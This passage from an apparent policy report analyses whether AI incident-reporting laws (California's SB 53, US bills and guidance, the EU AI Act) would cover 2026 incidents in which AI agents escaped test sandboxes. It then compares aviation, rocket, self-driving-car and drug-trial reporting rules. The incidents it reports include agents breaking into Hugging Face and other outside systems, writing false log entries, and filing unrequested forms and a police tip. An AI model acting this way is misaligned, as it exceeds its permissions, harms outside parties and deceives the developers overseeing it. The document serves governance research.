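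The guidance could in principle gain legal force in California. Under the section that Counsel Stack reproduces, the state's emergency office may designate a federal guidance document as another way to comply with SB 53's reporting duty. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declared that it would follow a designated document would violate state law if it then did not. It is doubtful that the October guidance qualifies, because it is about control incidents and its definition leaves out some events that California covers, such as a human stealing model weights and causing a death.

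### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it directly or indirectly leads to, so deception and dangerous capabilities do not qualify on their own. If a model lied to its evaluators without causing one of the harms the Act lists, that would not be a serious incident.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before an AI system or model reaches the market or enters service. This exemption depends on when a test takes place, whereas the American exclusions depend on what the test was meant to provoke. It therefore covers tests of both hacking skill and deception. Tests of a model already on the market fit the exemption less easily.

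The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A company might try out a recruitment system on actual job applicants. Under Article 60, a provider that tests certain high-risk systems in this way must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, as set out in Article 73. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, requires a defined class of providers to report directly to the AI Office instead, with the same deadlines.

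An escape from a test environment does not fit this rule well. The developer planned a simulated test, and the agent that broke into someone else's server was not being tested for its intended purpose. Still, it would be odd if the law required a report on a carefully planned trial with job applicants but exempted an uncontrolled attack on a company that had never agreed to take part. A regulator could argue that the exemption covers testing only while it stays inside the laboratory, but that limit is not written in the Act.

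Article 55 sets a separate reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which spells out that duty for companies that sign it, applies to serious incidents throughout a model's life cycle, including before release. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat such breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, so a developer could argue that a breach without one of the harms in the Act's definition still falls outside Article 55.

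### The Hugging Face break-in under each text

The July break-in shows how much these differences matter. Only California's law and the EU Act were in force at the time, so the results below for the other texts assume that they had applied to OpenAI.

The harm-based triggers in the state laws do not apply, because there were no deaths or injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception trigger, which Arnold and Llerena examined in July, could still apply.

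The first question under that trigger is whether the agents used deception against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, and the answer is arguable. They bypassed the controls by exploiting a software flaw, which is not necessarily deceptive. Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents may just have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's evidence of false log entries, published in August, strengthened the case for deception, although the entries were minor and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

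The testing exclusion is easier to overcome. OpenAI designed the test to measure whether models could exploit software flaws in practice targets. As KQED put it, the models "were told to hack", but they had no instructions to leave the test environment or attack another company. The test also wasn't designed to make them deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the event was arguably outside the exclusion, and the wording supports them. The exclusion would cover the event only if "this behavior" meant hacking in general, which the clause does not mention.

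Arnold and Llerena considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. The financial damage was limited, and a break-in at a technology company falls far short of mass casualties. There is a reasonable argument that the incident still satisfied this element, because the statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes disasters that a model causes through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control, and the agents had done both on a smaller scale. OpenAI could reply that it was testing the models because it already knew they might be dangerous hackers, so the break-in showed no material increase in risk. The definition does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase.

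The break-in is arguably reportable under the state laws, but the argument is weak. Removing the testing exclusion would not make it clearly reportable, because it would still be doubtful whether there was deception and whether risk increased.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the deception trigger would raise the same doubts, but OpenAI might have to report a loss of control because the agents had escaped its limits and it did not know they were attacking Hugging Face. On the narrow reading, OpenAI could argue that it was still able to shut the agents down once it noticed them.

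The deadline for the first report would also depend on this reading. OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. If that counted as a loss of control, the 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the duty arose only when the two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, after OpenAI had told the public.

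The AI Incident Reporting Act applies more clearly. The agents circumvented safeguards and obtained unauthorised access to systems, both of which it lists. OpenAI could rely on the testing exclusion only if it met all three conditions, and it would probably fail the first, because it had not designed the test to provoke attacks on outsiders. The second would also be hard to meet, because although the prototype was unreleased, customers were already using a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' use of a previously unknown software flaw could separately trigger the provision on cyber capabilities, which has no testing exclusion. A report would have been due within seven days.

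The break-in also meets the federal definition of a control incident. The agents took significant actions that nobody had told them to take, and they compromised OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and communication between agents. The internal escape would have qualified even without the attack on Hugging Face. However, the federal guidance did not exist in July, and following it is voluntary.

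How EU law applies is less certain, because the known effects do not clearly include any of the harms in the Act's definition. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, which might raise a fundamental-rights issue if personal data was involved, but this is speculative. The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines fit the event much better, because both cover serious cybersecurity breaches.

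OpenAI could also invoke the exemption for testing before release, because the prototype, which accounted for most of the activity, had never reached the market. A regulator could respond that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available and that the Code covers a model's whole life cycle. These competing arguments help to explain why Bastians and Herbosch considered the break-in reportable while Fischer and Presta found the law unclear. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI suggests that it believes it has authority over the matter, but the investigation does not settle how a court would interpret the exemption.

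### The other incidents

The table applies the same texts to the other incidents and includes the Hugging Face break-in for comparison. It assumes each text was in force and covered the developer and model concerned. "Yes" means the known facts appear to meet the definition, "no" means at least one necessary element appears to be missing, and "arguable" means the result depends on an unclear term or an unknown fact. The table also includes an incident not mentioned earlier. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that autonomous agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May.

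| Incident | State laws | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal guidance | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| German website (OpenAI) | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | No | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
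| Visa applications (Anthropic) | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | No |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | No | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |

The testing exclusion does not explain the "no" results under the state laws. The Medicare agent, for instance, was researching health spending, a task nobody had designed to elicit deception. Its break-in still falls outside the state laws because it caused no death or injury and there is no known sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. Under Moran's bill, the break-in would be reportable as unauthorised access to a system, and the exclusion would be hard to use because the agent was not in a hacking test.

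Gemini's break-ins are harder to classify. The contractor told the model to attack a fictional company, and the model attacked real systems that it mistook for the practice target. Google could argue that the model was following its instructions and that a hacking exercise had elicited the behaviour. The counterargument is that the contractor had authorised attacks only on the practice target. Under the federal guidance, this implicit limit may be enough, but it is debatable whether an action resulting from such a mix-up is "uninstructed".

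In Anthropic's two incidents, a model submitted forms on a public website and sent a message to a police tip line. Anyone could do either, and neither involved a conventional hack, so Moran's trigger for unauthorised access is a poor fit, although the broader language about undermining human control might apply. The federal guidance covers these cases more easily because its examples include unauthorised interactions with external parties. Hoefer reached a similar conclusion about the visa applications.

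Too little is public about the UK institute's test to give firm answers. OpenAI's account shows that models sometimes went beyond the scope of the test, but it is unclear how significant those actions were or whether they affected anyone outside the test.

### What Californian officials concluded

California is the only US state whose reporting duty was already in force during these incidents. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, which covered the remark, did not report which requirement the break-in failed to meet. If Snow meant the lack of injury or catastrophic risk, a similar attack outside a test would not be reportable either. If he was relying on the testing exclusion, the office was reading it more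 broadly than its wording suggests.

Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of false log entries. That evidence bears directly on whether the agents used deception, so the office had less evidence on that question in August than it would have had later. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which did not address whether the agents had used deception. Mission Local reported that SB 53 had not covered the German website or the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models either.

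Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said at the same hearing that it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Newsom's office defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

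Pressure to change the law grew after the hearing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted to toughen a law it had once opposed. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

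## How aviation and other transport report test failures

Aircraft, rockets and self-driving cars can also fail during tests, and transport regulators have long had to decide which of those failures companies must report. None of the main rules exempts a failure just because it happened during a test. The duty to report usually depends on who was in danger and how much damage there was. For rockets, it also depends on whether the operator told the regulator beforehand what might break.

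| System | Failures during tests | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft accidents | Covered | National Transportation Safety Board | Findings, and much of the evidence |
| US voluntary aviation reports | Accepted | NASA | A searchable database without names |
| EU aviation occurrences | Covered, except on some experimental aircraft | The employer, then an aviation authority | Yearly reviews of combined data |
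| US commercial rockets | Covered, unless the operator named the failure in advance and it harmed no outsider | Federal Aviation Administration | A short summary |
| Self-driving cars, California's rules in 2023 | Covered on public roads | Department of Motor Vehicles | Crash reports and yearly data on failures |
| Self-driving cars, federal order of 2021 | Covered on public roads | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Data on each crash, partly redacted |

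### Regulator, investigator and collector

Three federal bodies share responsibility for aviation safety in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and pilots, and punishes violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. NASA, the space agency, collects confidential reports from people who work in aviation.

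The NTSB is independent of the FAA because a regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to an accident. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, so unlike METR at OpenAI, it does not need a company's invitation. It also publishes evidence such as interview transcripts and engineering studies in public dockets. Federal law keeps the board's own report out of lawsuits for damages, and this use restriction makes it easier for the board to write frankly about causes. NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new safety recommendations that year. Proposals for an AI investigation board often take the NTSB as their model.

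### Accidents on test flights

The operator of a civil aircraft must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident. Under the federal definition, which CustomsMobile reproduces, an accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft. The purpose of the flight doesn't matter, so a crash during a test flight counts.

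The legal definition of an accident is narrower for uncrewed aircraft. If nobody dies or is seriously hurt, damage counts only when the aircraft holds an airworthiness certificate. The destruction of an uncertified prototype drone in an empty field is therefore not an accident under this definition. This exception does not apply to a passenger jet prototype with a crew on board.

Operators must also notify the NTSB immediately of certain events even if nobody is hurt, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. Other warning signs in a test programme may stay inside the company. In April 2011 a prototype Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in New Mexico while its crew was practising a take-off with one engine at reduced power, killing all four people on board. The NTSB found that the jet had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier test flights and that Gulfstream had not adequately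 investigated why. The rolls were evidence that the wing could stall sooner than the company had calculated.

Neither of the earlier rolls had ended in an accident, so they came to light only after the fatal test. Knowing about them sooner might have prevented the accident. The accident reporting system did produce a thorough public account of the fatal test. American aviation reporting therefore covers tests, but it still has the weakness that Arnold and Llerena criticise in triggers based on harm.

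### Confidential reports to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System was a response to this kind of missed warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. United Airlines had a similar incident before the crash. According to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, United reported it, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* instead describes the warning as "shared within company only".

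The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, and NASA's system followed in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system and NASA runs it, so people report mistakes to a different agency from the one that punishes them. According to the FAA, pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others may report any situation in which they think safety was compromised. A test pilot could therefore report an odd roll that caused no damage, but reporting is voluntary.

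NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 2,040 a week. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and combine reports of the same event. They may telephone the reporter to clarify details. Staff then remove everything that could identify the reporter, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original. Selected de-identified reports go into a public database. The programme's director said in 2012 that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2012).

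NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, but it can alert those who can. It had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one alert that year, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for open pavement. Reports to the system also led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits pilots to essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight.

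People who report their own violations can avoid a fine or a suspension of their licence if they meet four conditions, which NASA quotes from an FAA circular:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

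Even then, the waiver removes only the penalty. The FAA may still formally find that the person broke a rule, and it can learn of the violation from other evidence. The waiver is not the only reason people report, since AOPA put the share of reports unrelated to any rule violation at about 42%.

The "should have known" standard is useful for AI laws because it stops a person from gaining time by failing to notice something obvious. California's 15-day deadline runs only from discovery. NASA's method of protecting reporters by removing their names would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an anonymous report could have come from any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a detailed account of a model's escape would often identify the developer even with every name removed.

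### Mandatory reports in the European Union

The European Union legally requires people to report and protects those who do. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, controllers and other aviation workers to report listed events that may pose a significant safety risk. They must report within 72 hours of learning of the event, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to pass the report to its aviation authority, which may be a national body or the EU's aviation agency.

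An "occurrence" under the regulation includes an event that could endanger people if nobody corrects the problem, even if it harms no one. The regulation has no general exception for test flights. It excludes some research and experimental aircraft that are likely to exist only in very small numbers, although member states can choose to include them. That exclusion would not cover a prototype of an airliner meant for mass production.

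After reporting an event, an employer that finds an actual or potential safety risk must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days, and final results normally within three months. Authorities share the reports through a European database. The public gets only yearly reviews with combined, anonymised information, so it learns less about individual events than it does from an NTSB docket.

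Under the European regulation, employers may not punish staff for events they report, and member states generally may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they discovered only through a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability. The regulation is an attempt to keep some accountability without discouraging reports of ordinary mistakes.

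### Rocket failures named in advance

The American rules on commercial rockets, called Part 450, contain a true testing exclusion, with much more detailed conditions than those in the AI laws. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all commercial launch licensing now falls under Part 450.

The FAA calls a reportable failure a mishap. The FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* lists nine kinds, including a serious injury, a malfunction of a safety-critical system, an unplanned loss of the vehicle, and hazardous debris landing outside the planned area. Failing to complete a launch or re-entry as planned is also a mishap, even if nobody is in danger. Only events within FAA-licensed activities count, so a ground test outside the licence that destroys a rocket is not a mishap.

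The operator must notify the FAA immediately of a death or serious injury and within 24 hours of any other mishap. A written report is due within five days and must include the known sequence of events, where dangerous debris fell, and possible consequences for similar vehicles (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). The operator must then investigate the root causes and, unless the FAA agrees otherwise, put preventive measures in place before the next flight.

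A failure is exempt from this process if it qualifies as "test-induced damage". The operator must coordinate the possible damage with the FAA early enough for the agency to evaluate it before the flight. The application must describe the test's objectives, limits, expected outcomes, procedures and risks, including what the operator is unsure about. The damage must stay within what the operator and the FAA discussed. It must not cause a serious injury or death, damage property unrelated to the licensed activity, or send hazardous debris outside the planned area.

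Before the fourth flight of SpaceX's Starship in June 2024, for example, the FAA agreed that three kinds of failure during the upper stage's return would not require an investigation: a failure of the heat shield, a loss of control by the flaps, and an engine failure during the landing burn.

SpaceX lost both Starship's booster and its upper stage on the rocket's ninth flight, on 27 May 2025, but only one of the two failures qualified. The booster broke apart soon after starting its landing burn. SpaceX had been using it for experiments, including tilting it further against the airflow on the way down to increase drag. The upper stage lost control of its orientation in space, and SpaceX lost contact with it about 46 minutes into the flight.

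Wall (2025), in *FAA requires SpaceX to investigate Starship Flight 9 mishap*, reported that the FAA required an investigation only of the upper stage. Before the launch, the agency had approved an exception that covered the booster's loss. Nobody reported an injury from the upper stage, and SpaceX expected all of the stage's debris to fall inside the planned area. The loss of the upper stage was still a mishap because the vehicle had not completed its flight as planned and no approved exception covered the loss.

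SpaceX nevertheless investigated both stages and traced their losses to separate structural problems, according to *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* (2025). In the statement quoted by The Spokesman-Review (2025), the FAA named a failed fuel component as the probable cause of the upper stage's loss but gave no cause for the booster's. The exception removed the FAA's requirement that SpaceX investigate the booster's loss.

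A booster failure on another flight can still count as a mishap. In May 2026 the booster on Starship's twelfth flight failed to relight all of its engines and hit the Gulf of Mexico at high speed. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reported that the FAA required an investigation before the next launch, although there were no reports of injury or damage to public property. The FAA closed the review on 13 July, 52 days after the flight. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reported that SpaceX had identified four corrective actions, and that wrong settings in an engine alarm system had contributed to the failure.

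SpaceX led both investigations under FAA oversight. *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit and investigative arm of Congress, found that the FAA had always let the launch company investigate its own mishap. The agency had no criteria for deciding when to allow this and had not evaluated how well the practice worked. The NTSB can also investigate, as it did after a pilot died in a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. The two agencies divide such work under an agreement described by the NTSB (2022).

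The public usually sees only a summary of the company's report. When the FAA (2023) closed the investigation of the first Starship flight, it announced that SpaceX had to take 63 corrective actions and described some of them in general terms. Journalists had to file a freedom of information request to obtain the report on the seventh flight, which exploded over the Caribbean in January 2025. Vogell and Philip (2026), in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, describe that report as heavily redacted. The FAA refused to release information showing where the debris fell, although people living or flying nearby might have wanted to know. The report revealed that SpaceX had used tourists' videos to track the debris.

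Launch companies have criticised the mishap rules as too broad. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, which advises the agency and is not FAA policy, says the definition of a mishap has a "chilling effect". Companies that build many cheap prototypes expect to destroy some, and the committee considers grounding a company after a failure that endangered nobody a punishment. The committee would treat most losses inside the planned hazard area as "anomalies" that do not require a formal mishap investigation, and companies would not have to name them beforehand.

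The committee has a reasonable point about cost, because a mishap can delay the next flight. Reporting an AI incident under the state laws causes no such delay, so the case for exempting harmless failures is weaker there. The current exception also requires a company to write down the failures it expects in advance, which makes it hard to claim afterwards that it expected whatever happened. The committee's proposal would remove this useful requirement.

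A similar rule for AI would have required OpenAI to describe the ExploitGym test before running it, including the limits of the test environment and how agents might get past them. The attack on Hugging Face would not have been exempt, because it affected another company's property. OpenAI would have had to report even the agents' earlier takeover of an internal software service, unless it had named that possibility in advance.

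Two differences make the rule harder to apply to AI. The FAA licenses launches, so it already has staff reviewing each company's plans, whereas the state AI laws do not require a licence to train or test a model. Engineers can also calculate where debris might fall and draw a hazard area on a map. It is harder to predict where an AI agent will go once it reaches the internet, so an AI rule would probably have to treat any contact with outside systems as leaving the hazard area.

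### Self-driving cars on public roads

Regulators have required much more reporting from companies that test self-driving vehicles on public roads, among people who have not agreed to take part, than from companies that test on private tracks. Under the rules in force in 2023, a company testing in California had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 10 days about any collision that caused injury, death or property damage. The DMV published these reports.

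Companies also had to report every year on "disengagements", when a test car left self-driving mode because the technology had failed or the driver had to take over immediately for safety. This unusual rule made many near misses during testing reportable and public. But the numbers were hard to compare, because companies drove on different roads and used their own judgement about which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that told its drivers to take over early could look worse than one that let its cars get into dangerous situations. Publishing raw counts of AI near misses could also encourage developers to test less cautiously or classify fewer events as failures.

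Rules in one state also gave companies a reason to test in another. In December 2016 Uber tested cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the rules did not apply because a person had to supervise the cars. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which had no comparable reporting rules. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. The NTSB investigated the crash and criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight.

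A federal duty followed in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The order covered test cars as well as cars on sale, provided the crash happened on a publicly accessible road and the system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, which NHTSA extended to five days in June 2025. The agency publishes data on the crashes, but companies can ask it to withhold details they consider confidential, including the written description.

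A company can file a report on time and still withhold the most important fact, as Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

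Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV said the company showed it a video that ended with the first stop, and that the DMV later learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found that staff had tried to play it all but had trouble with the internet connection. They did not mention the dragging aloud, even though they knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had intended to deceive them.

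Cruise had also omitted the dragging from its first written report to NHTSA. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for commercial service. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It paid another $500,000 under a deal with federal prosecutors in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation.

The car had been operating without a safety driver, but the reporting problem would have been the same in an ordinary supervised test. Regulators discovered the omission because a video existed and more than one agency was asking questions. A single authority relying on California's "short and plain statement" about an AI incident would be less likely to notice what a developer had left out.

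### The 737 MAX simulator messages

Boeing's 737 MAX raised a different problem, because a disputed simulator finding did not reach the officials who needed it. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then expanded it during development to work at much lower speeds.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need. In November 2016 he told a colleague in a private message that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator. He added that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", because he had previously told them the system operated only in rare conditions. The group was not told that MCAS had been expanded to operate in a wider range of conditions, and its 2017 report on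 pilot training did not mention the system.

Faulty sensor data activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing gave Forkner's messages to the Justice Department in early 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until October 2019.

Prosecutors treated the messages as evidence of a crime. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion and that he had been complaining about a faulty simulator. Boeing had also said in 2019 that the simulator was still being tested. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022.

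The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove Forkner committed fraud. It does not settle whether Boeing should have told the training group what the software could do. Accident notification rules did not cover the 2016 simulator session, because no aircraft was in flight. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the software change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for training said they did not.

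In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information when they seek approval for an airliner, including information about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Manufacturers must disclose this even if no incident has occurred, and the FAA can withhold approval if the information is missing. No American AI regulator has that power over a frontier model, so an incident report may be the first detailed account of a dangerous test result that a government receives.

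## How medicine reports harm in trials and after approval

Drug companies must report harm while they are still testing a product, and some of medicine's strictest reporting duties apply only at that stage. In the United States, a doctor running a trial of an experimental drug must immediately tell the company about every serious adverse event, meaning any serious medical problem associated with the use of the drug, even if the drug doesn't seem to have caused it. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug, a doctor who prescribes it can usually choose whether to report a patient's reaction. The stricter duty makes sense during testing because that is when doctors know least about a drug.

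### Serious, unexpected and plausibly caused by the drug

The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, applies to the trial's sponsor, usually the drug company. (IND stands for "investigational new drug".) The sponsor must send an expedited report of any event that meets three conditions:

- It is serious. It causes death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect, or it threatens the patient's life. Other events can count if they need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes.
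- It is unexpected. The investigator brochure, which tells trial doctors what is known about the drug, does not list it or lists only a milder or less specific form.
- There is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it.

The evidence needed for a report can fall well short of proof that the drug caused the harm. One case of severe liver injury may be enough, because such injuries are rare and drugs are a known cause. Heart attacks in a trial of elderly patients are harder to interpret, because some patients would have had one anyway. The sponsor should report them only if a comparison shows they are more common among people taking the drug.

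The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report an event after determining that it qualifies. For a fatal or life-threatening reaction, it has 7 days after first receiving the information, so it cannot gain time by prolonging its analysis. The 15-day deadline is easier to delay this way, as is California's deadline for reporting AI incidents.

Suppose the brochure for a new drug lists hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver. If a participant is hospitalized with hepatitis of the kind listed, the reaction is serious and the drug may well have caused it, but the sponsor does not have to file an expedited report because the reaction is expected. If another participant develops hepatic necrosis, in which liver tissue dies, the reaction is unexpected because it is more severe than anything in the brochure. The sponsor must report it within 15 days, or within 7 if it threatens the participant's life.

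A reaction doesn't count as "expected" just because similar drugs cause it. Even if the brochure mentions that other drugs of the same class cause necrosis, necrosis stays unexpected until the brochure lists it for this drug. The sponsor therefore has to list expected reactions in advance, much as a launch company must name possible failures before a flight. A similar document could help separate routine from surprising results in AI tests.

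Expected reactions can go into periodic reports, such as the sponsor's annual report to the FDA, as UC Irvine explains in its advice to researchers. But if a serious reaction becomes clearly more common than the brochure or trial plan indicated, the sponsor must send an expedited report of the increase.

Some trials are designed to count deaths or other serious outcomes. A trial of a heart drug, for instance, may test whether the drug reduces deaths. The sponsor reports those deaths as the trial plan describes and ordinarily doesn't send an expedited report of each one. This is the closest the rule comes to the testing exclusion in the American AI laws. But if a participant dies of a severe allergic reaction to the drug, the sponsor must send an expedited report even though the trial was already counting deaths.

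The rule also covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. A sponsor must report findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, such as signs that a drug causes cancer or birth defects, even if someone else ran the tests. An AI evaluation that reveals a dangerous capability gives a similar warning, but the three state AI laws do not require a report for such a result alone.

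A rule restricting how reports can be used gives sponsors limited protection. Sending a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, and the sponsor may deny that it did. The rule does not stop the FDA from acting on what it learns.

### Who learns of a reaction, and what they can do

The sponsor sends an expedited report to the FDA and to every investigator it supplies with the drug, including those in its other trials. An investigator is the doctor responsible for a trial at one site. Two other groups protect participants. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, approves and oversees research on people. Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee of independent experts, who can see which participants received the drug while the treating doctors still do not know.

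| Who | What they learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Every serious adverse event that investigators see | Change the trial, warn participants or stop giving the drug |
| FDA | Expedited and periodic reports | Demand more information within 15 days, or halt the trial |
| Investigators | Expedited reports from all sites | Watch for the reaction and change a participant's care |
| Ethics board | Expedited reports and other unanticipated problems | Require changes or withdraw its approval |
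| Data monitoring committee | Results as they accumulate, by treatment group | Recommend that the sponsor change or stop the trial |

Drug trials carry a duty to tell other investigators about dangerous reactions, so a doctor in Boston should hear about a reaction in Denver soon enough to look for it in the Boston participants. AI reporting laws have no equivalent duty. When Irregular's tests went wrong with models from several developers in 2026, no American reporting law required the developer that found out first to warn the others.

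### Most expedited reports told the FDA little

The trial rule has also produced many nearly useless reports. From 2006 to 2014, the FDA's office for cancer and blood disease drugs received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year. In 2010, the FDA revised the rule to discourage reports with little sign that the drug was responsible. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016), a paper by a team led by the FDA's Jonathan Jarow, found that companies sent slightly more reports per drug application after the change. The team also audited 160 randomly chosen reports from 2015 and judged only 22 (14%) informative.

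According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), 54% of the reports concerned reactions that the sponsor had already listed as expected, and only 38 met all three conditions. Of those 38, 16 described events that the researchers classed as "anticipated", which left the 22 informative reports. In the FDA's usage, anticipated events are those that are likely in the patients being studied whether or not they take the drug, such as the growth of a tumour in a cancer trial.

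The sample came from one office, and many of the patients were already very ill, so the share of useful reports may be higher elsewhere. The result is still a serious warning, because these sponsors had detailed definitions and years of practice. Jarow's team blamed differences between countries' rules, fear of liability, and unclear thresholds for judging groups of events together. Companies may be sued for leaving out an important report but lose little by sending a useless one. Investigators and officials then have to read the useless reports, which the team warned could hide real signs of danger.

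The FDA tried again in December 2025 with new guidance that aims to reduce "over-reporting", according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025). RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported that the final version changed the advice on analysing events in groups, so that sponsors less often need to find out who received the drug. Since 1 April 2026, sponsors have also had to send reports of individual reactions to the FDA's adverse event database instead of submitting them as PDF files, a practice the agency called "inefficient and labor intensive", according to Eglovitch's *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance* (2024).

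Participants at an expert meeting held by CTTI, a partnership that works to improve clinical trials, considered the quality of safety reports more important than improvements to the electronic portal (CTTI, 2021).

Ethics boards may also receive more reports under the new guidance, which requires investigators to give their board every report that meets the expedited criteria. According to *How Should Sponsors, Investigators, and IRBs Navigate the FDA’s Updated IND Safety*, by the commercial ethics board WCG, one research contractor told WCG that it had previously forwarded only reports that changed how the trial ran. WCG now passes these reports to the FDA unless it has evidence that the agency already knows about them. This is a useful check on sponsors, but it could give the FDA duplicates.

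### Public databases after approval

After approval, reporting to the FDA extends beyond trial staff. Manufacturers of drugs and devices must report certain harm, doctors and patients may report voluntarily, and the agency publishes much of what it receives. Until 2026 it used seven separate databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, according to the FDA.

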